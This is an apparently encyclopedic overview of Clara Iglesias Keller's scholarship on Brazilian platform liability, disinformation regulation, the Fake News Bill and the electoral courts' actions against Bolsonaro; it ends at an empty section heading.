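# Clara Iglesias Keller on platform and AI regulation in Brazil and Europe

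## State regulation of the internet and the liability of platforms, 2018 to 2025

Clara Iglesias Keller is a Brazilian legal scholar who works on the regulation of digital technologies and the media. Approaching the subject through public law, she studies who may legitimately make rules for online platforms and, more recently, for artificial intelligence, and what happens to democratic institutions when courts or companies make those rules instead of parliaments. According to her Weizenbaum Institute staff profile, *Dr. Clara Iglesias Keller*, she leads the research group "Technology, Power, and Domination" at the institute in Berlin. She is also a visiting professor at the Instituto de Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa in Brazil and a founding member of the executive committee of the Platform Governance Research Network.

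Her early career was largely in Brazil. *Clara Iglesias Keller, Dr*, a biography from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, lists a master's degree (2011) and a doctorate (2019) in public law from the Rio de Janeiro State University, and an LLM in information technology, media and communications law from the London School of Economics (2012). She worked as counsel to media companies and law firms, served on the advisory board of Brazil's audiovisual regulator, and did empirical research on the rulings of Brazilian courts at the Fundação Getulio Vargas. From October 2019 to April 2020 she held a fellowship at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg.

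Brazil is the main case in Keller's work from these years. In 2014 the country adopted the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965/2014), a statute on users' rights and the liability of online services. Under this law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, narrowed this rule. Keller had criticised the rule for leaving too much to courts and companies, but she had also argued against striking it down. Both positions rest on a view of regulation she developed in her doctoral thesis.

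### Exception, harmonisation and legitimacy

She defended the thesis in August 2019, and Lumen Juris published a book with the same title that year. The title means "National regulation of internet services: exception, legitimacy and the role of the state". *Regulação nacional de serviços na Internet* (Keller, 2019) covers services that reach their users over the internet, from search engines and social networks to ride-hailing apps and video streaming. By "regulation" she means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. She uses the wider term "governance" for everything that steers conduct online, including technical standards, terms of service and software design.

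The "exception" of the title goes back to a dispute in the 1990s. John Perry Barlow, in "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", denied that governments had any authority over the network. The lawyers David Johnson and David Post argued more moderately that a network without borders needed its own law, because existing law depends on territory. Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig then pointed out that the people who write the internet's software already regulate it, because users can do online only what the software permits. This point, if accepted, undermines the idea of a space free of regulation and shifts the debate to who should regulate and by what means.

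Keller's own contribution is to distinguish cyberlibertarianism from exceptionalism, which the literature often conflates. Cyberlibertarianism is the belief that states cannot or should not regulate the internet. Exceptionalism is the weaker belief that the internet is unlike other things, which could justify either no regulation or regulation designed for it. Keller rejects cyberlibertarianism and keeps a moderate form of exceptionalism. She relies on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who says that anyone who calls the internet an exception must say what it is an exception to. It is not an exception to the reach of law, because states can punish the people behind every service. It does seem exceptional as a means of communication, because its design is decentralised and anyone can launch a new service on it without asking permission. Keller argues that legislators should know these features and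 avoid destroying them by accident.

*Entre exceção e harmonização* (Keller, 2019) and its English counterpart, *Exception and Harmonization* (Keller, 2020), a discussion paper published by HIIG, address the practical side of the dispute. "Harmonisation" here means extending to a new service the rules that already bind its older competitors. It raises the question of whether ride-hailing apps should follow the rules for taxis, streaming services those for broadcasters, and social networks those for publishers. Keller (2020) complains that interested parties fight over such questions sector by sector, and that policy swings between stretching old laws and making exceptions, which often means doing nothing.

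Keller now considers state action necessary. She argues that self-regulation is unlikely to stop the sale of personal data, surveillance and the spread of harmful content, because these are so closely tied to the large companies' business models. She also rejects the opposite extreme, a closed national internet like China's. On the question of how states should act, she draws on scholars of regulation such as Colin Scott and Julia Black, who had described how states increasingly regulate through private bodies, voluntary codes and technical design as well as statutes.

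In the thesis, Keller gives two requirements for a national rule to be legitimate: democratic participation and efficiency. By efficiency she means roughly that the rule achieves its purpose in the technical setting where it applies. A measure can fail either requirement. Court orders that block whole websites to contain one item of content tend not to contain it. In her view, a French law that allows terrorist propaganda sites to be blocked without a judge's decision restricts free communication out of proportion to its aim. The two requirements can also conflict, since a court or a company may act faster than a legislature, or with better information, but lack a democratic mandate. Much of her argument about Brazil concerns this conflict.

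She asks three questions of any regulatory scheme: why regulate, who regulates, and how. She adds the promotion of innovation to the usual reasons for regulating, such as market failure and the protection of rights. She favours co-regulation, in which the state and private firms share the task under state supervision, and looks for instruments more flexible than commands and penalties. She then tests Brazil's 2018 data protection law and the liability rule of the Marco Civil against these standards. She finds that in both cases lawmakers served innovation only by giving entrepreneurs legal certainty, and showed little interest in experimenting with institutions.

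### Article 19 of the Marco Civil

Before 2014, Brazil had no statute on intermediary liability (when a service is liable for harm caused by other people's content that it carries), so judges improvised. Keller's *Policy by judicialization* includes the standard example, the Cicarelli case, in which a television personality and her boyfriend sued YouTube over an intimate video of them filmed in a public place. A court ordered all of YouTube blocked in Brazil, and the site stayed offline there for almost 48 hours, but copies of the video immediately appeared on other sites.

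Article 19 of the Marco Civil replaced this improvisation with a single test. A platform owes damages for a user's post only if a court specifically orders it to remove the post and it fails to do so in time, within the technical limits of its service. A complaint from the injured person is not enough, though the platform may still choose to remove the post under its own terms of use.

There were two exceptions. For intimate images published without consent, Article 21 requires removal after a simple notice from the person concerned. For copyright, the legislature promised a separate statute. Without that statute, the courts applied notice and takedown, under which a service becomes liable if it fails to act after being notified of unlawful content (Massaro and Reis, 2025, *From Shield to Scrutiny*).

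The argument for Article 19 is that a company will take down too much if it risks damages for every post it leaves up and risks little by removing posts. If only a court order can trigger liability, the company has no such reason to remove lawful speech. Defenders of free expression, including the civil-society groups behind the Manila Principles of 2015, had recommended this model internationally. The model also let new businesses estimate their legal risks in advance.

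### Courts as makers of policy

Keller accepts this case, but she objects that the debate went no further than weighing free expression against quick removal, and that few people had asked how public policy is affected when courts are the only place where the public can check a platform. She took up that question in a 2019 conference paper, which became the 2020 journal article "Policy by judicialisation". Judicialisation means that courts settle policy questions that legislatures or governments would normally decide.

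Keller takes her method from the debate over health care lawsuits in Brazil. Brazilians regularly sue the state for medicines or treatments that the public health system does not provide, citing a constitutional right to health, and judges regularly order the state to supply them. Each order may be just to the patient, but together the orders can disrupt health budgets and plans that no judge considered. The legal scholar Jane Gonçalves had sorted the objections to this practice into three groups in order to answer them. Keller asks how far each group of objections applies to the liability of platforms.

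The first objection is that judges lack the legitimacy to make policy, because they are unelected and bypass the people's representatives. Keller thinks this is the weakest of the three objections here, because freedom of expression is an individual right and courts exist to protect such rights, against majorities if necessary. Judges also spend no public money in these cases, unlike in the health cases. But freedom of expression may also require the state to act, for instance by securing diversity in the media. Keller considers the objection stronger there, because such measures are primarily the responsibility of the legislature and the executive.

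Institutional capacity gives her more to work with. A judge sees one dispute, through the evidence that two parties bring, and may misjudge both the technology and the wider effects of the order. The Cicarelli order went wrong in both ways. Keller's other evidence comes from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for federal law outside constitutional matters, which reviewed 98 of its own decisions and drew general rules from them:

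- Platforms are not strictly liable, that is, liable without fault, for illegal content from users.
- Nobody can require them to filter posts in advance.
- They should maintain minimally effective means of identifying their users.
- Courts should not press them to remove content at once, because the pressure would encourage them to censor lawful posts.

The STJ also required plaintiffs to supply the exact web address of the offending content, and held that damages may rise the longer a platform delays. The rule against strict liability is ordinary statutory interpretation, but the rule against advance filtering is close to a policy decision, and requiring an exact address presupposes knowledge of how content circulates. Keller argues that a body with the relevant expertise should have made these rules, whether or not they are sensible.

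The last objection is that regulation by courts is selective, because they act only when someone sues. Keller draws three consequences from this. People who can afford a lawsuit get public scrutiny of what a platform did to them, but in a country as unequal as Brazil many others do not. Companies keep discretion over everything that never reaches a judge, so a system that looks like state regulation works largely as self-regulation. And because no law obliged companies to explain those other decisions, most content moderation took place without transparency or accountability. This seems to be the strongest part of the article, because the problem would remain even if judges were better informed and decided well.

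Keller also mentions briefly that judges did not always apply Article 19. Fábio Carvalho Leite studied suits against Facebook in the Rio de Janeiro courts and found that judges awarded damages in 65% of the cases examined, despite the exemption. Keller calls such studies preliminary, and this one covers only one company in one state. But if the figure is close to typical, companies had much less protection in practice than the text of the law provided.

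She looked to Germany for an alternative. The Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to run a complaints procedure with deadlines and to publish reports on it every six months. In the thesis, Keller classes this as co-regulation and finds it too modest, because the reporting duty covered complaints under certain criminal provisions but did not cover the far larger volume of content companies remove under their own rules. She still thought it a better direction than creating a new regulator, which might frighten platforms into removing even more.

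### Why she defended the rule she had criticised

In December 2019 the STF was due to rule on whether Article 19 was constitutional. The case began when a woman found a fake Facebook profile in her name being used to insult her friends. She reported it, but Facebook removed it only after a judge ordered it to. She also sought damages. An appeal panel in Piracicaba, in the state of São Paulo, awarded them and held Article 19 unconstitutional, and Facebook appealed to the STF.

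That week Keller (2019), in *Online content regulation in Brazil faces risk of setback*, argued that the Court should leave Article 19 standing. In her view, it was the only way a public authority in Brazil could scrutinise how platforms handle content, whereas Germany had a system of supervision and Canada had procedural safeguards before removal. She expected ending Article 19 to bring back the legal uncertainty of the years before 2014, when different judges followed different rules. She also argued that private companies alone would decide what users may say, and that the fear of damages would push them towards removing too much.

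The post is consistent with the article. Keller had objected to a system in which courts were the only public check, and removing that check would make the system worse. Her argument about legal certainty is weaker. If the Rio figures are right, Brazilian judges were already following different rules while Article 19 was in force, so abolishing it would reduce legal certainty less than she supposed.

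### The ruling of 2025 and its clarification

The Court did not decide the case until 26 June 2025, more than five years later, when it declared Article 19 partially unconstitutional by eight votes to three. Massaro and Reis report that the majority held that the 2014 liability shield no longer protected fundamental rights or democracy. The rapporteur, Justice Dias Toffoli, had wanted to strike the article down completely and replace it with strict liability for a wide range of content, but the Court did not go that far. By the time of the ruling, Congress had shelved the Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020), the main proposal for regulating platforms.

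On 17 June 2026 it clarified the ruling. WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, gives the rules that apply until Congress legislates:

| Content or service | When the provider is liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general; accounts reported as fake | If it fails to remove the content after a notice, unless it shows reasonable doubt about the illegality after a diligent review |
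| Crimes and civil wrongs against honour, such as defamation | Only if it disobeys a court order |
| E-mail, private messages, closed video or voice meetings; services that do not interfere with the flow of information | Only if it disobeys a court order |
| Paid advertisements, paid boosting, artificial distribution | Even without notice, because the law presumes fault; the provider escapes by proving prompt and diligent action |
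| Mass circulation of listed serious content, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse material and antidemocratic acts | If its systems fail as a whole; a single post is not enough |
| Goods sold on marketplaces | Under consumer law |

In defamation cases, however, once a court has held a post unlawful, platforms must remove identical copies when notified, without a further court order. The Court also imposed general duties on providers: a notice system, due process for users, annual transparency reports, accessible complaint channels and a legal representative in Brazil. It expressly excluded strict liability. The rules apply from 5 August 2025, and the clarification gave providers 60 days to set up the measures required by the duty of care for serious content.

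Keller warned against complete invalidation before the Court drew its distinctions. Comparing her warning with these rules therefore applies her reasons to a ruling she could not have foreseen in detail.

Keller's fear that public scrutiny would disappear has not come true, at least on paper. Transparency reports, complaint channels and due process are much like the measures whose absence she criticised in 2019, and they cover decisions that no one takes to court. But no one supervises them. In *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability*, Barata (2025) works from Justice Luiz Fux's opinion and faults the Court for not addressing the need for an independent regulator like those in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Without one, enforcement depends on lawsuits, which bring the selectivity that Keller described.

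Her prediction about legal certainty has held up better. Massaro and Reis find the category of "unlawful acts" so broad that it could cover posts about drug policy or reproductive rights. They add that the Court did not say how much content amounts to a systemic failure, so one judge might find it in ten posts and another only in hundreds. They wrote before the clarification, which gave platforms the defence of reasonable doubt and kept services that do not interfere with the flow of information under the old rule. That should help smaller services in particular. Each judge still seems to be free to set the threshold for systemic failure.

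For most unlawful content, Brazil now has the regime Keller warned against, in which a private notice can expose a platform to damages. Massaro and Reis expect this to give platforms strong incentives to remove too much. Barata expects the same, especially where companies must judge whether political speech glorifies a coup. Their arguments rest on incentives, and neither text includes a count of lawful posts that platforms have removed because of the ruling. But the exception for honour, which lets platforms wait for a judge's decision in defamation cases, covers much of what worried Keller. Defamation claims make up a significant share of removal suits in Brazil, and most of the lawsuits that a Brazilian monitoring project classes as harassment of journalists rely on them.

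The unequal burden of going to court that Keller found in the old system has partly shifted from victims to users whose posts are removed. A victim of a fake profile, for example, can now put a platform under legal pressure by sending a notice, without hiring a lawyer. A user whose lawful post is removed after a mistaken notice can complain to the platform, but must go to court, and bear the costs, to have a public authority review the decision. Keller did not discuss this shift in 2019, though it follows readily from her analysis of who can afford to sue.

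The ruling is most relevant to the objection Keller had thought weakest. Courts ordinarily decide questions such as whether one post defames one person, but in June 2025 the STF sorted content into classes, set a standard of liability for each, and imposed reporting duties on a whole industry. According to Barata, it justified this with the doctrine that fundamental rights oblige the state to create the conditions for their protection, including against private parties. Keller had assigned that task primarily to the legislature and the executive, and had accepted that the case against courts is stronger when they take it on.

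The Court seems to have recognised this difficulty, since it called on Congress to legislate and made its own rules provisional. But Congress had been deadlocked for years, which Hartmann and Kira (2025), in *Between Courts and Congress*, attribute to political polarisation and intensive lobbying by the platforms. Before the ruling, they also argued that no rule of liability for individual posts could deal with recommendation systems, which determine what millions of people see, and that judicial review alone could not fill the gap.

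## How to regulate disinformation: her argument from 2021 and the Fake News Bill

Through her work on disinformation, Keller came to doubt the value of rules for individual posts several years before Hartmann and Kira did. In 2021 she was coordinating the Digital Disinformation Hub at the Leibniz Institute in Hamburg. By then, many countries had passed or proposed laws against false information online, first after the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, and again during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Don't Shoot the Message*, Keller (2021) argued that parliaments should regulate how platforms operate and use personal data, rather than the content of messages. Brazil's Congress was then debating the Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020). Later drafts of the bill included both the kind of rule she recommends and the kind she warns against.

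### Intent, symptoms and second-order effects

Keller follows Alice Marwick and colleagues in defining disinformation as false or misleading information that people spread intentionally, for profit, to cause harm, or to advance political or ideological goals. Misinformation is also false, but the people who spread it don't mean to do harm. An invented story about a candidate is disinformation when its inventor spreads it, but misinformation when an aunt who believes it forwards it to her family.

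Intent matters to Keller because a law that also covered honest mistakes would restrict ordinary participation in public debate, which is often noisy and inaccurate. Limiting the law to intentional falsehoods reduces this danger, but whoever enforces it must still decide whether a statement is false, so she does not think the narrower definition makes a ban safe.

Keller thinks a law should not depend on the claims that disinformation polarises voters or decides elections. Many proposals make these assumptions, but researchers dispute the evidence for both. She follows the social scientists Andreas Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder, who treat disinformation as a symptom of changes in public communication, not their cause. Platforms now distribute political messages alongside parties and news media. They influence which messages get attention through ranking and content moderation, using criteria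 that outsiders cannot inspect. Meanwhile, the older media are losing their business model. Keller adds Jeanette Hofmann's argument that representative institutions were losing support long before the internet became a mass medium, so technology cannot be the whole explanation either.

If disinformation is only a symptom, deleting false statements does not change the conditions that let them spread. Keller still finds grounds for a law in what David Karpf calls "second-order effects". According to Karpf, disinformation can damage a democracy without deceiving many voters, because it weakens the norms that restrain corruption and abuse of power among elites. Keller also includes loss of trust in institutions and the press, and discrimination against minorities and immigrants, among these effects.

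Claims about these effects are easier to accept than claims about election results, but they are also empirical. Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues, in a study Keller cites, linked exposure to fake news to lower trust in the media, but also to higher trust in government among people whose side is in power. The damage to trust seems less uniform than her argument implies.

### Content, data and structure

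Keller sorts laws and bills by their regulatory target, meaning the thing they try to change, which need not be the person they bind.

Content rules treat disinformation as illegal speech, and some punish the speaker. Ethiopia's Proclamation 1185/2020 provides for prison sentences, and Malaysia, Cambodia and Kenya approved similar provisions. Brazil's Law 13.834/2019 makes it a crime to trigger an investigation by accusing an innocent person of an offence for electoral purposes. Other content rules apply to intermediaries. China's Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to act against disinformation, and Belarus allows its Ministry of Information to block social media without going to court. Under France's Law 2018-1202, an interested party can ask a judge for an expedited order to stop false information from spreading before an election. Keller considers the threat of prison more harmful than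 an incentive for platforms to remove too much, and thinks it is safer to give these decisions to a judge than to a ministry.

Data rules limit the collection, sharing and use of personal data. They are relevant to disinformation because political campaigns use data about people's beliefs and behaviour to send tailored messages to selected groups, a practice known as microtargeting. These messages may manipulate their recipients, and they exclude everyone else from the discussion. Keller includes general data protection laws in this category, along with rules such as Japan's, which largely prohibit campaigns from collecting voters' personal data and sending voters personalised messages.

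Structural rules address how platforms run their business. They can require platforms to publish transparency reports, notify users of moderation decisions and follow a fair procedure, provide tools for reporting content, and disclose political advertising. Her examples are Germany's NetzDG, the Digital Services Act (DSA), then still a proposal, the transparency duties in the same French law, and PL 2630. She leaves competition law aside.

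The NetzDG shows how the categories overlap. Besides its reporting duty, it required platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, with unlawfulness defined by 22 offences in the German criminal code. Keller counts the reports as structural regulation, and she cites the removal duty as an example of a rule that targets platforms but regulates content.

### Can the state avoid judging content?

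Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state may regulate disinformation because of its second-order effects on democracy and on rights.
2. These effects depend partly on how platforms distribute information and use data.
3. A content rule requires someone to decide what is true, and imposes that decision on everyone else.
4. A content rule does not change how platforms distribute information.
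5. Data and structural rules can change this, and they restrict speech less.
6. So a parliament that legislates against disinformation should aim at data or structure.

Keller's argument depends mostly on the third premise. She accepts that the law may prohibit hate speech or defamation, and that courts may establish the facts of a particular case afterwards. She objects to general statutes that make an official, a judge or a company the arbiter of truth. Her fear of abuse has some support. Cipers, Meyer and Lefevere (2023), in *Government responses to online disinformation unpacked*, found that authoritarian countries generally write broad laws on disinformation, often into their penal codes, while democracies with a free press focus more on elections, media and education. This does not show that a narrow content rule would be abused in a country with independent courts.

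Keller acknowledges that the fifth premise is less secure, because structural regulation was too new in 2021 to have produced evidence of success. She also concedes that this kind of regulation works within the existing distribution of power and might even strengthen the platforms, because it accepts their role and lets them decide how to comply.

Some structural rules avoid judgments about content. A company can report how many posts it removed, and explain each removal to the user, without any authority deciding which posts were false. But the DSA, which the EU adopted in 2022, also requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services. Barata (2023), in *Regulating Online Platforms Beyond the Marco Civil in Brazil*, objects that a platform must then decide what is illegal and which lawful speech creates an unacceptable risk. This moves the decision about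 content from the state to the company. Data rules can raise the same problem, as Keller notes, since a limit on data use for "political purposes" requires someone to decide what is political. The more a duty demands a particular result, the more it requires a judgment about speech, so her distinction is better read as one of degree.

Her argument is harder to sustain for elections. A false report that a candidate has withdrawn, published the night before the vote, does its damage within hours, long before any transparency report appears. Structural rules can help only if they have changed how a platform works before the campaign begins. Keller says little about speed in the article. By her own account, an urgent case could still go to a judge, which would bring back the problems of judicialisation she had described a year earlier.

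### The wider list of 2024

Keller, Charlotte Freihse and Cathleen Berger (2024) examined 66 state measures in 17 countries in *State actions against disinformation: Towards a healthy public sphere*, a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They sorted the measures by aim into five groups: mitigating false information, governing digital intermediaries, improving government communication, strengthening media pluralism and journalism, and building public institutions.

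Data no longer has its own heading in the report, which also gives the state a role beyond passing laws. In 2021 Keller had left fact-checking and media literacy mainly to journalists and civil society, but the report also covers governments that fund or run such work, as Canada and the United States did on the war in Ukraine. The report lists government communication partly because governments can be the source of the problem. When Jair Bolsonaro's government withheld and delayed Covid-19 figures in 2020, Brazilian journalists formed a consortium to publish reliable data.

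Keller and colleagues keep to the earlier position on criminal penalties, calling the risk to human rights disproportionate. They also warn that governments may test speech rules during elections and then extend them to other times. They class the NetzDG as regulation of intermediaries because it covers more than disinformation and includes transparency reports. They call the DSA a milestone but doubt how far it can curb disinformation, which also spreads through television and politicians' speeches. They wrote before the DSA's effects were known, so their caution was not based on evidence of how it had worked.

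### The Fake News Bill, version by version

Keller says little about PL 2630 in either work. In 2021 she cites it as a structural proposal that lists addressing disinformation among its aims and provides for transparency in content moderation and political advertising. In 2024 she and her co-authors mention it as one of several attempts at platform regulation that had not yet succeeded. The analysis below applies her categories to the bill, but is not hers.

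Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed the bill in 2020, and the Senate approved it that year. Besides the transparency duties, the Senate's text included Article 10, which required messaging services to record who had forwarded messages that reached large numbers of people and to keep those records for three months. This data rule conflicts with the purpose Keller gives such rules, because it would have increased the personal data companies hold about private conversations.

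The Chamber of Deputies then revised the text. *Brazilian Fake News Bill* (2023), an article in the journal *Javnost*, assesses the last version before the 2022 election against three approaches to regulation, which focus on speech, data and market power. It finds that this version provides strong accountability for content moderation but only limited control over market power.

The 2023 draft went further. It followed a failed attempt to overthrow Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's new government and a series of violent attacks in schools. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil CSOs call on legislators to hold digital platforms accountable*, the government suggested changes modelled on the NetzDG, the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Bill. The draft covered social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil. The table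 applies Keller's targets to the provisions that Barata describes.

| Provision of the 2023 draft | Target | Who judges the content |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to publish, communicate and review moderation decisions | Structure | The platform, under its own rules |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Structure, partly content | The platform |
| Liability for damage caused by advertisements | Structure, partly content | A court, afterwards |
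| "Security protocol" when a risk is imminent or a platform's response is inadequate | Content | An administrative authority that the draft does not name |
| Notices from users | Content | In effect the user, because a valid notice counts as proof that the platform knew of the infringement |
| Protection of journalistic content and official accounts from removal | Content | The law favours certain speakers; courts can restore accounts |
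| Crime of spreading "untrue facts" that threaten elections or physical safety | Content | A criminal court |

None of these provisions has personal data as its main target, and the later ones in the table are the kind Keller advises against.

Barata also criticizes these provisions most strongly. He argues that the crime of spreading untrue facts would let the state prosecute political speech during elections, when such speech matters most. Under the security protocol, an authority could dictate a platform's moderation decisions in whole areas, and a platform that disobeyed would be strictly liable for the resulting damage. The draft specified no appeal. The DSA also allows for crisis protocols, but it sets more detailed conditions, and a platform that fails to follow one keeps its protection from liability. The DSA generally preserves the principle that platforms are not liable for content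 they don't know about, and relies on supervision and fines to enforce their other duties.

Access Now's *Settled human rights standards as building blocks for platform accountability and regulation* (2023) makes a related criticism. The digital rights organisation found that the bill lacked checks and balances suited to Brazil's institutions, although supporters often cited the DSA as a democratic precedent. A large part of the difficulty was the missing regulator. In Keller's terms, the draft set out why and how to regulate but left open who would do it. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2025) notes that the choice of an enforcement body could alter Brazil's model of internet governance, in which government shares decisions with companies, experts and civil society.

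Supporters of the bill were more worried about what platforms already did without public control. According to SOMO's *Brazil: Big Tech cries 'censorship' and spreads disinformation*, the senators wanted to hold companies responsible for the harm they caused by enabling disinformation and hate speech. The case seems strongest for paid content, because a company that takes money to spread a message further is promoting it and has a chance to check it first. The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in its 2025 ruling on Article 19.

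By Keller's standards, the bill's opponents were right to object to the crime and the security protocol, and its supporters were right to defend the rules on transparency and fair procedure. The two sets of rules did not depend on each other. Barata himself writes that most of the text followed the European approach of not regulating content directly, so Congress could probably have deleted the worst provisions and kept a useful law.

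The Chamber of Deputies postponed the vote on the Fake News Bill twice, which Keller and colleagues describe as a victory for the platforms and right-wing parties. The Brazilian Report attributes the delay to conservative lawmakers and company lobbying. SOMO cites a count of 1,850 lobbying meetings by large technology companies between 2019 and 2025, though not all of them concerned this bill. Scofield and Viana, in *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"*, argue that the fight also changed the companies' relationship with the far right. In 2024 the Chamber's speaker, Arthur Lira, shelved the bill, saying that the accusation of censorship had "contaminated" it, and set up a working group instead. Deputies aligned with Bolsonaro introduced another bill, 4691/2024, which Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil on the Verge of Succumbing* says would be of little or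 no use against fake news.

### What Congress has done since

In early December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets. Panho (2026), in *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*, reports that the bill now goes to the Senate and could place large technology companies under Cade, Brazil's competition authority. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, stressed that the text expressly forbids interference in content moderation or freedom of expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. He had reason to stress this because in July lobbyists had been invoking the Fake News Bill to keep the new bill from a vote, as described in Jornal de Brasília's *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (2026).

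The digital markets bill addresses market power, which PL 2630 hardly touched and which Keller admitted transparency duties would leave in place. It is therefore not a successor to PL 2630 in substance. Content moderation remains under the Supreme Court's rules.

A separate attempt to regulate social media in elections has stalled. Motta wanted digital campaign rules in order to contain Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Motta define com centrão proposta de reforma eleitoral e quer regular propaganda* (2026). In November he appointed 19 deputies and gave them 15 days, with a possible extension, according to Correio do Povo's *Hugo Motta anuncia grupo de trabalho para discutir propaganda eleitoral*. By 2 December the group had never met, and Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026) reported that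 the matter would probably wait until 2027. That leaves the detailed rules for online campaigning with the electoral court.

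## Brazil's courts against disinformation, from the 2018 election to the AI rules for campaigns

The electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), has written rules for online campaigns since 2017. Together with the STF, it was also the main check on President Jair Bolsonaro, who spread disinformation himself. In *Facing disinformation in democratic backsliding* (2024), Keller and Diego Werneck Arguelhes, a law professor at Insper in São Paulo, ask what a democracy can do when elected officials use disinformation against the institutions that restrain them. By "democratic backsliding" they mean the gradual undermining of a democracy by those who govern it. Their case is Brazil from 2018 to 2022, mostly under Bolsonaro.

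They doubt that better information can solve this problem. People often share a false story to show which side they are on, whether or not they believe it. One study they cite found that fact-checking in the 2018 election mostly did not make voters less willing to accept rumours about candidates. If corrections do not persuade a politician's supporters, someone has to hold the politician to account. With Congress deadlocked over the Fake News Bill, that task fell to judges.

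### The powers of the two courts

The STF rules on the constitutionality of laws and also tries criminal cases against Brazil's president, ministers and members of Congress. The TSE runs elections, issues the rules for them and judges the disputes, three roles that many countries separate. Three of its seven members are STF judges, one of whom always presides. The TSE's president controls much of its agenda and can issue urgent orders alone.

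A few people therefore held a wide range of powers. In 2022 the STF judge Alexandre de Moraes presided over the TSE while leading the STF's main investigation into disinformation. Keller and Arguelhes think this concentration of power explains more of the courts' response to disinformation than judicial independence does. An independent court with ordinary powers would have had to wait for someone to bring a case.

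### What the courts did, 2019 to 2023

The STF's chief justice opened the investigation known as the Fake News Inquiry in March 2019 to examine online attacks on the court and its members. The STF did not traditionally start investigations. For this one, it relied on a previously unused internal rule about conduct on its premises and extended the rule to threats made anywhere online.

The STF and Bolsonaro first clashed directly during the pandemic. He denied the scientific evidence on Covid-19 and opposed most distancing measures, but the court held unanimously that local governments could impose their own. His position was unpopular across the political spectrum, and the court gained public support. Keller and Arguelhes consider that support decisive for the court's later stance against him.

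From 2020 the inquiry led to connected investigations into politicians, businessmen, soldiers, ordinary Bolsonaro voters and platforms. Judges in these cases ordered posts removed and accounts blocked. In March 2022 Moraes blocked the messaging app Telegram throughout Brazil because it had disobeyed orders to remove several channels. He lifted the block after Telegram complied.

The TSE set its most important precedents in October 2021, in two cases about the 2018 election. The first concerned a microtargeted WhatsApp campaign that had spread falsehoods in Bolsonaro's favour. The court found no violation on the facts, but held that such a campaign could count as an abuse of economic power and of the media, for which a politician can lose office. In the second case, it applied that reasoning to remove Fernando Francischini, a state legislator in Paraná, from his seat for spreading false claims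 about the voting machines.

For the 2022 election the TSE began with milder measures: literacy campaigns, fact-checking, and agreements in which platforms promised to label election content and open reporting channels. On 20 October, ten days before the runoff between Bolsonaro and Lula, it went much further. Resolution 23,714 allowed it to:

- act against disinformation about the electoral process without waiting for a complaint;
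- order platforms to remove "knowingly false" or "gravely decontextualized" content at once, with fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each hour of delay;
- suspend accounts that repeatedly published such content;
- extend a removal order to identical posts, by decision of the TSE's president alone;
- suspend access to a platform that repeatedly disobeyed.

The STF upheld the resolution, which Keller and Arguelhes find unsurprising given the overlap between the two courts.

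The best-known case began in July 2022, when Bolsonaro told dozens of foreign diplomats that the voting system was unreliable and that electoral judges were working for Lula. In August the TSE ordered Facebook, Instagram and YouTube to remove videos of the speech. The PDT, a centre-left party, sued. On 30 June 2023 the TSE voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from office for eight years for abuse of political power and of the media.

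### A defence with costs

Keller and Arguelhes conclude that judges were a key reason why Brazil remained a democracy. The other reasons they give are that Congress did not support Bolsonaro's plans to weaken the STF and that he failed to win over the army and the air force for a coup. The case study shows that the courts had effective powers and used them, but it cannot show how much the rulings on disinformation contributed to the outcome. The timing complicates this further, because the TSE barred Bolsonaro eight months after he had lost, so during the 2022 campaign disqualification could only work as a threat.

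Keller and Arguelhes then describe the harm this defence may have done, starting with damage to the courts' reputation for impartiality. Bolsonaro campaigned against the judges as political enemies, and each new measure against him could seem to confirm this. In the surveys they cite, 45% of respondents trusted the STF shortly after the riots of January 2023 and 44% did not. A year later, 42% trusted it and 51% did not. They warn against reading too much into figures from such a tense period, and a change over one year could have many causes. But if public support helped the judges resist Bolsonaro, losing it would make the next confrontation harder. In November 2023 the Senate approved a constitutional amendment limiting what STF judges can order individually.

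Keller and Arguelhes worry that precedents could reach beyond their original cases and restrict freedom of expression. Brazilian law has long restricted speech more tightly during campaigns, to keep the contest fair. Once the same judges defend elections and democracy in general, the stricter standard may become the ordinary one. The TSE has already held that it can fine people and remove content after an election if the falsehood concerns the voting system. In November 2023 the STF held a newspaper liable for a 1995 interview in which a politician was accused of a bomb attack, departing from its earlier, more permissive decisions on the press. Keller and Arguelhes consider it too early to call this a trend.

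The WhatsApp ruling raises a related difficulty. The TSE treated messaging apps like broadcasters and newspapers in order to apply the rules on media abuse. If that comparison holds generally, an order to block Telegram may also have to respect the constitutional rules for broadcasters, a question the courts have not settled.

Keller and Arguelhes also warned that Bolsonaro appointees could lead the TSE in the 2026 election. They would have the same powers to remove content and bar candidates that the court had used to protect the 2022 election, and could use them to attack the 2026 one.

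### Two outside assessments

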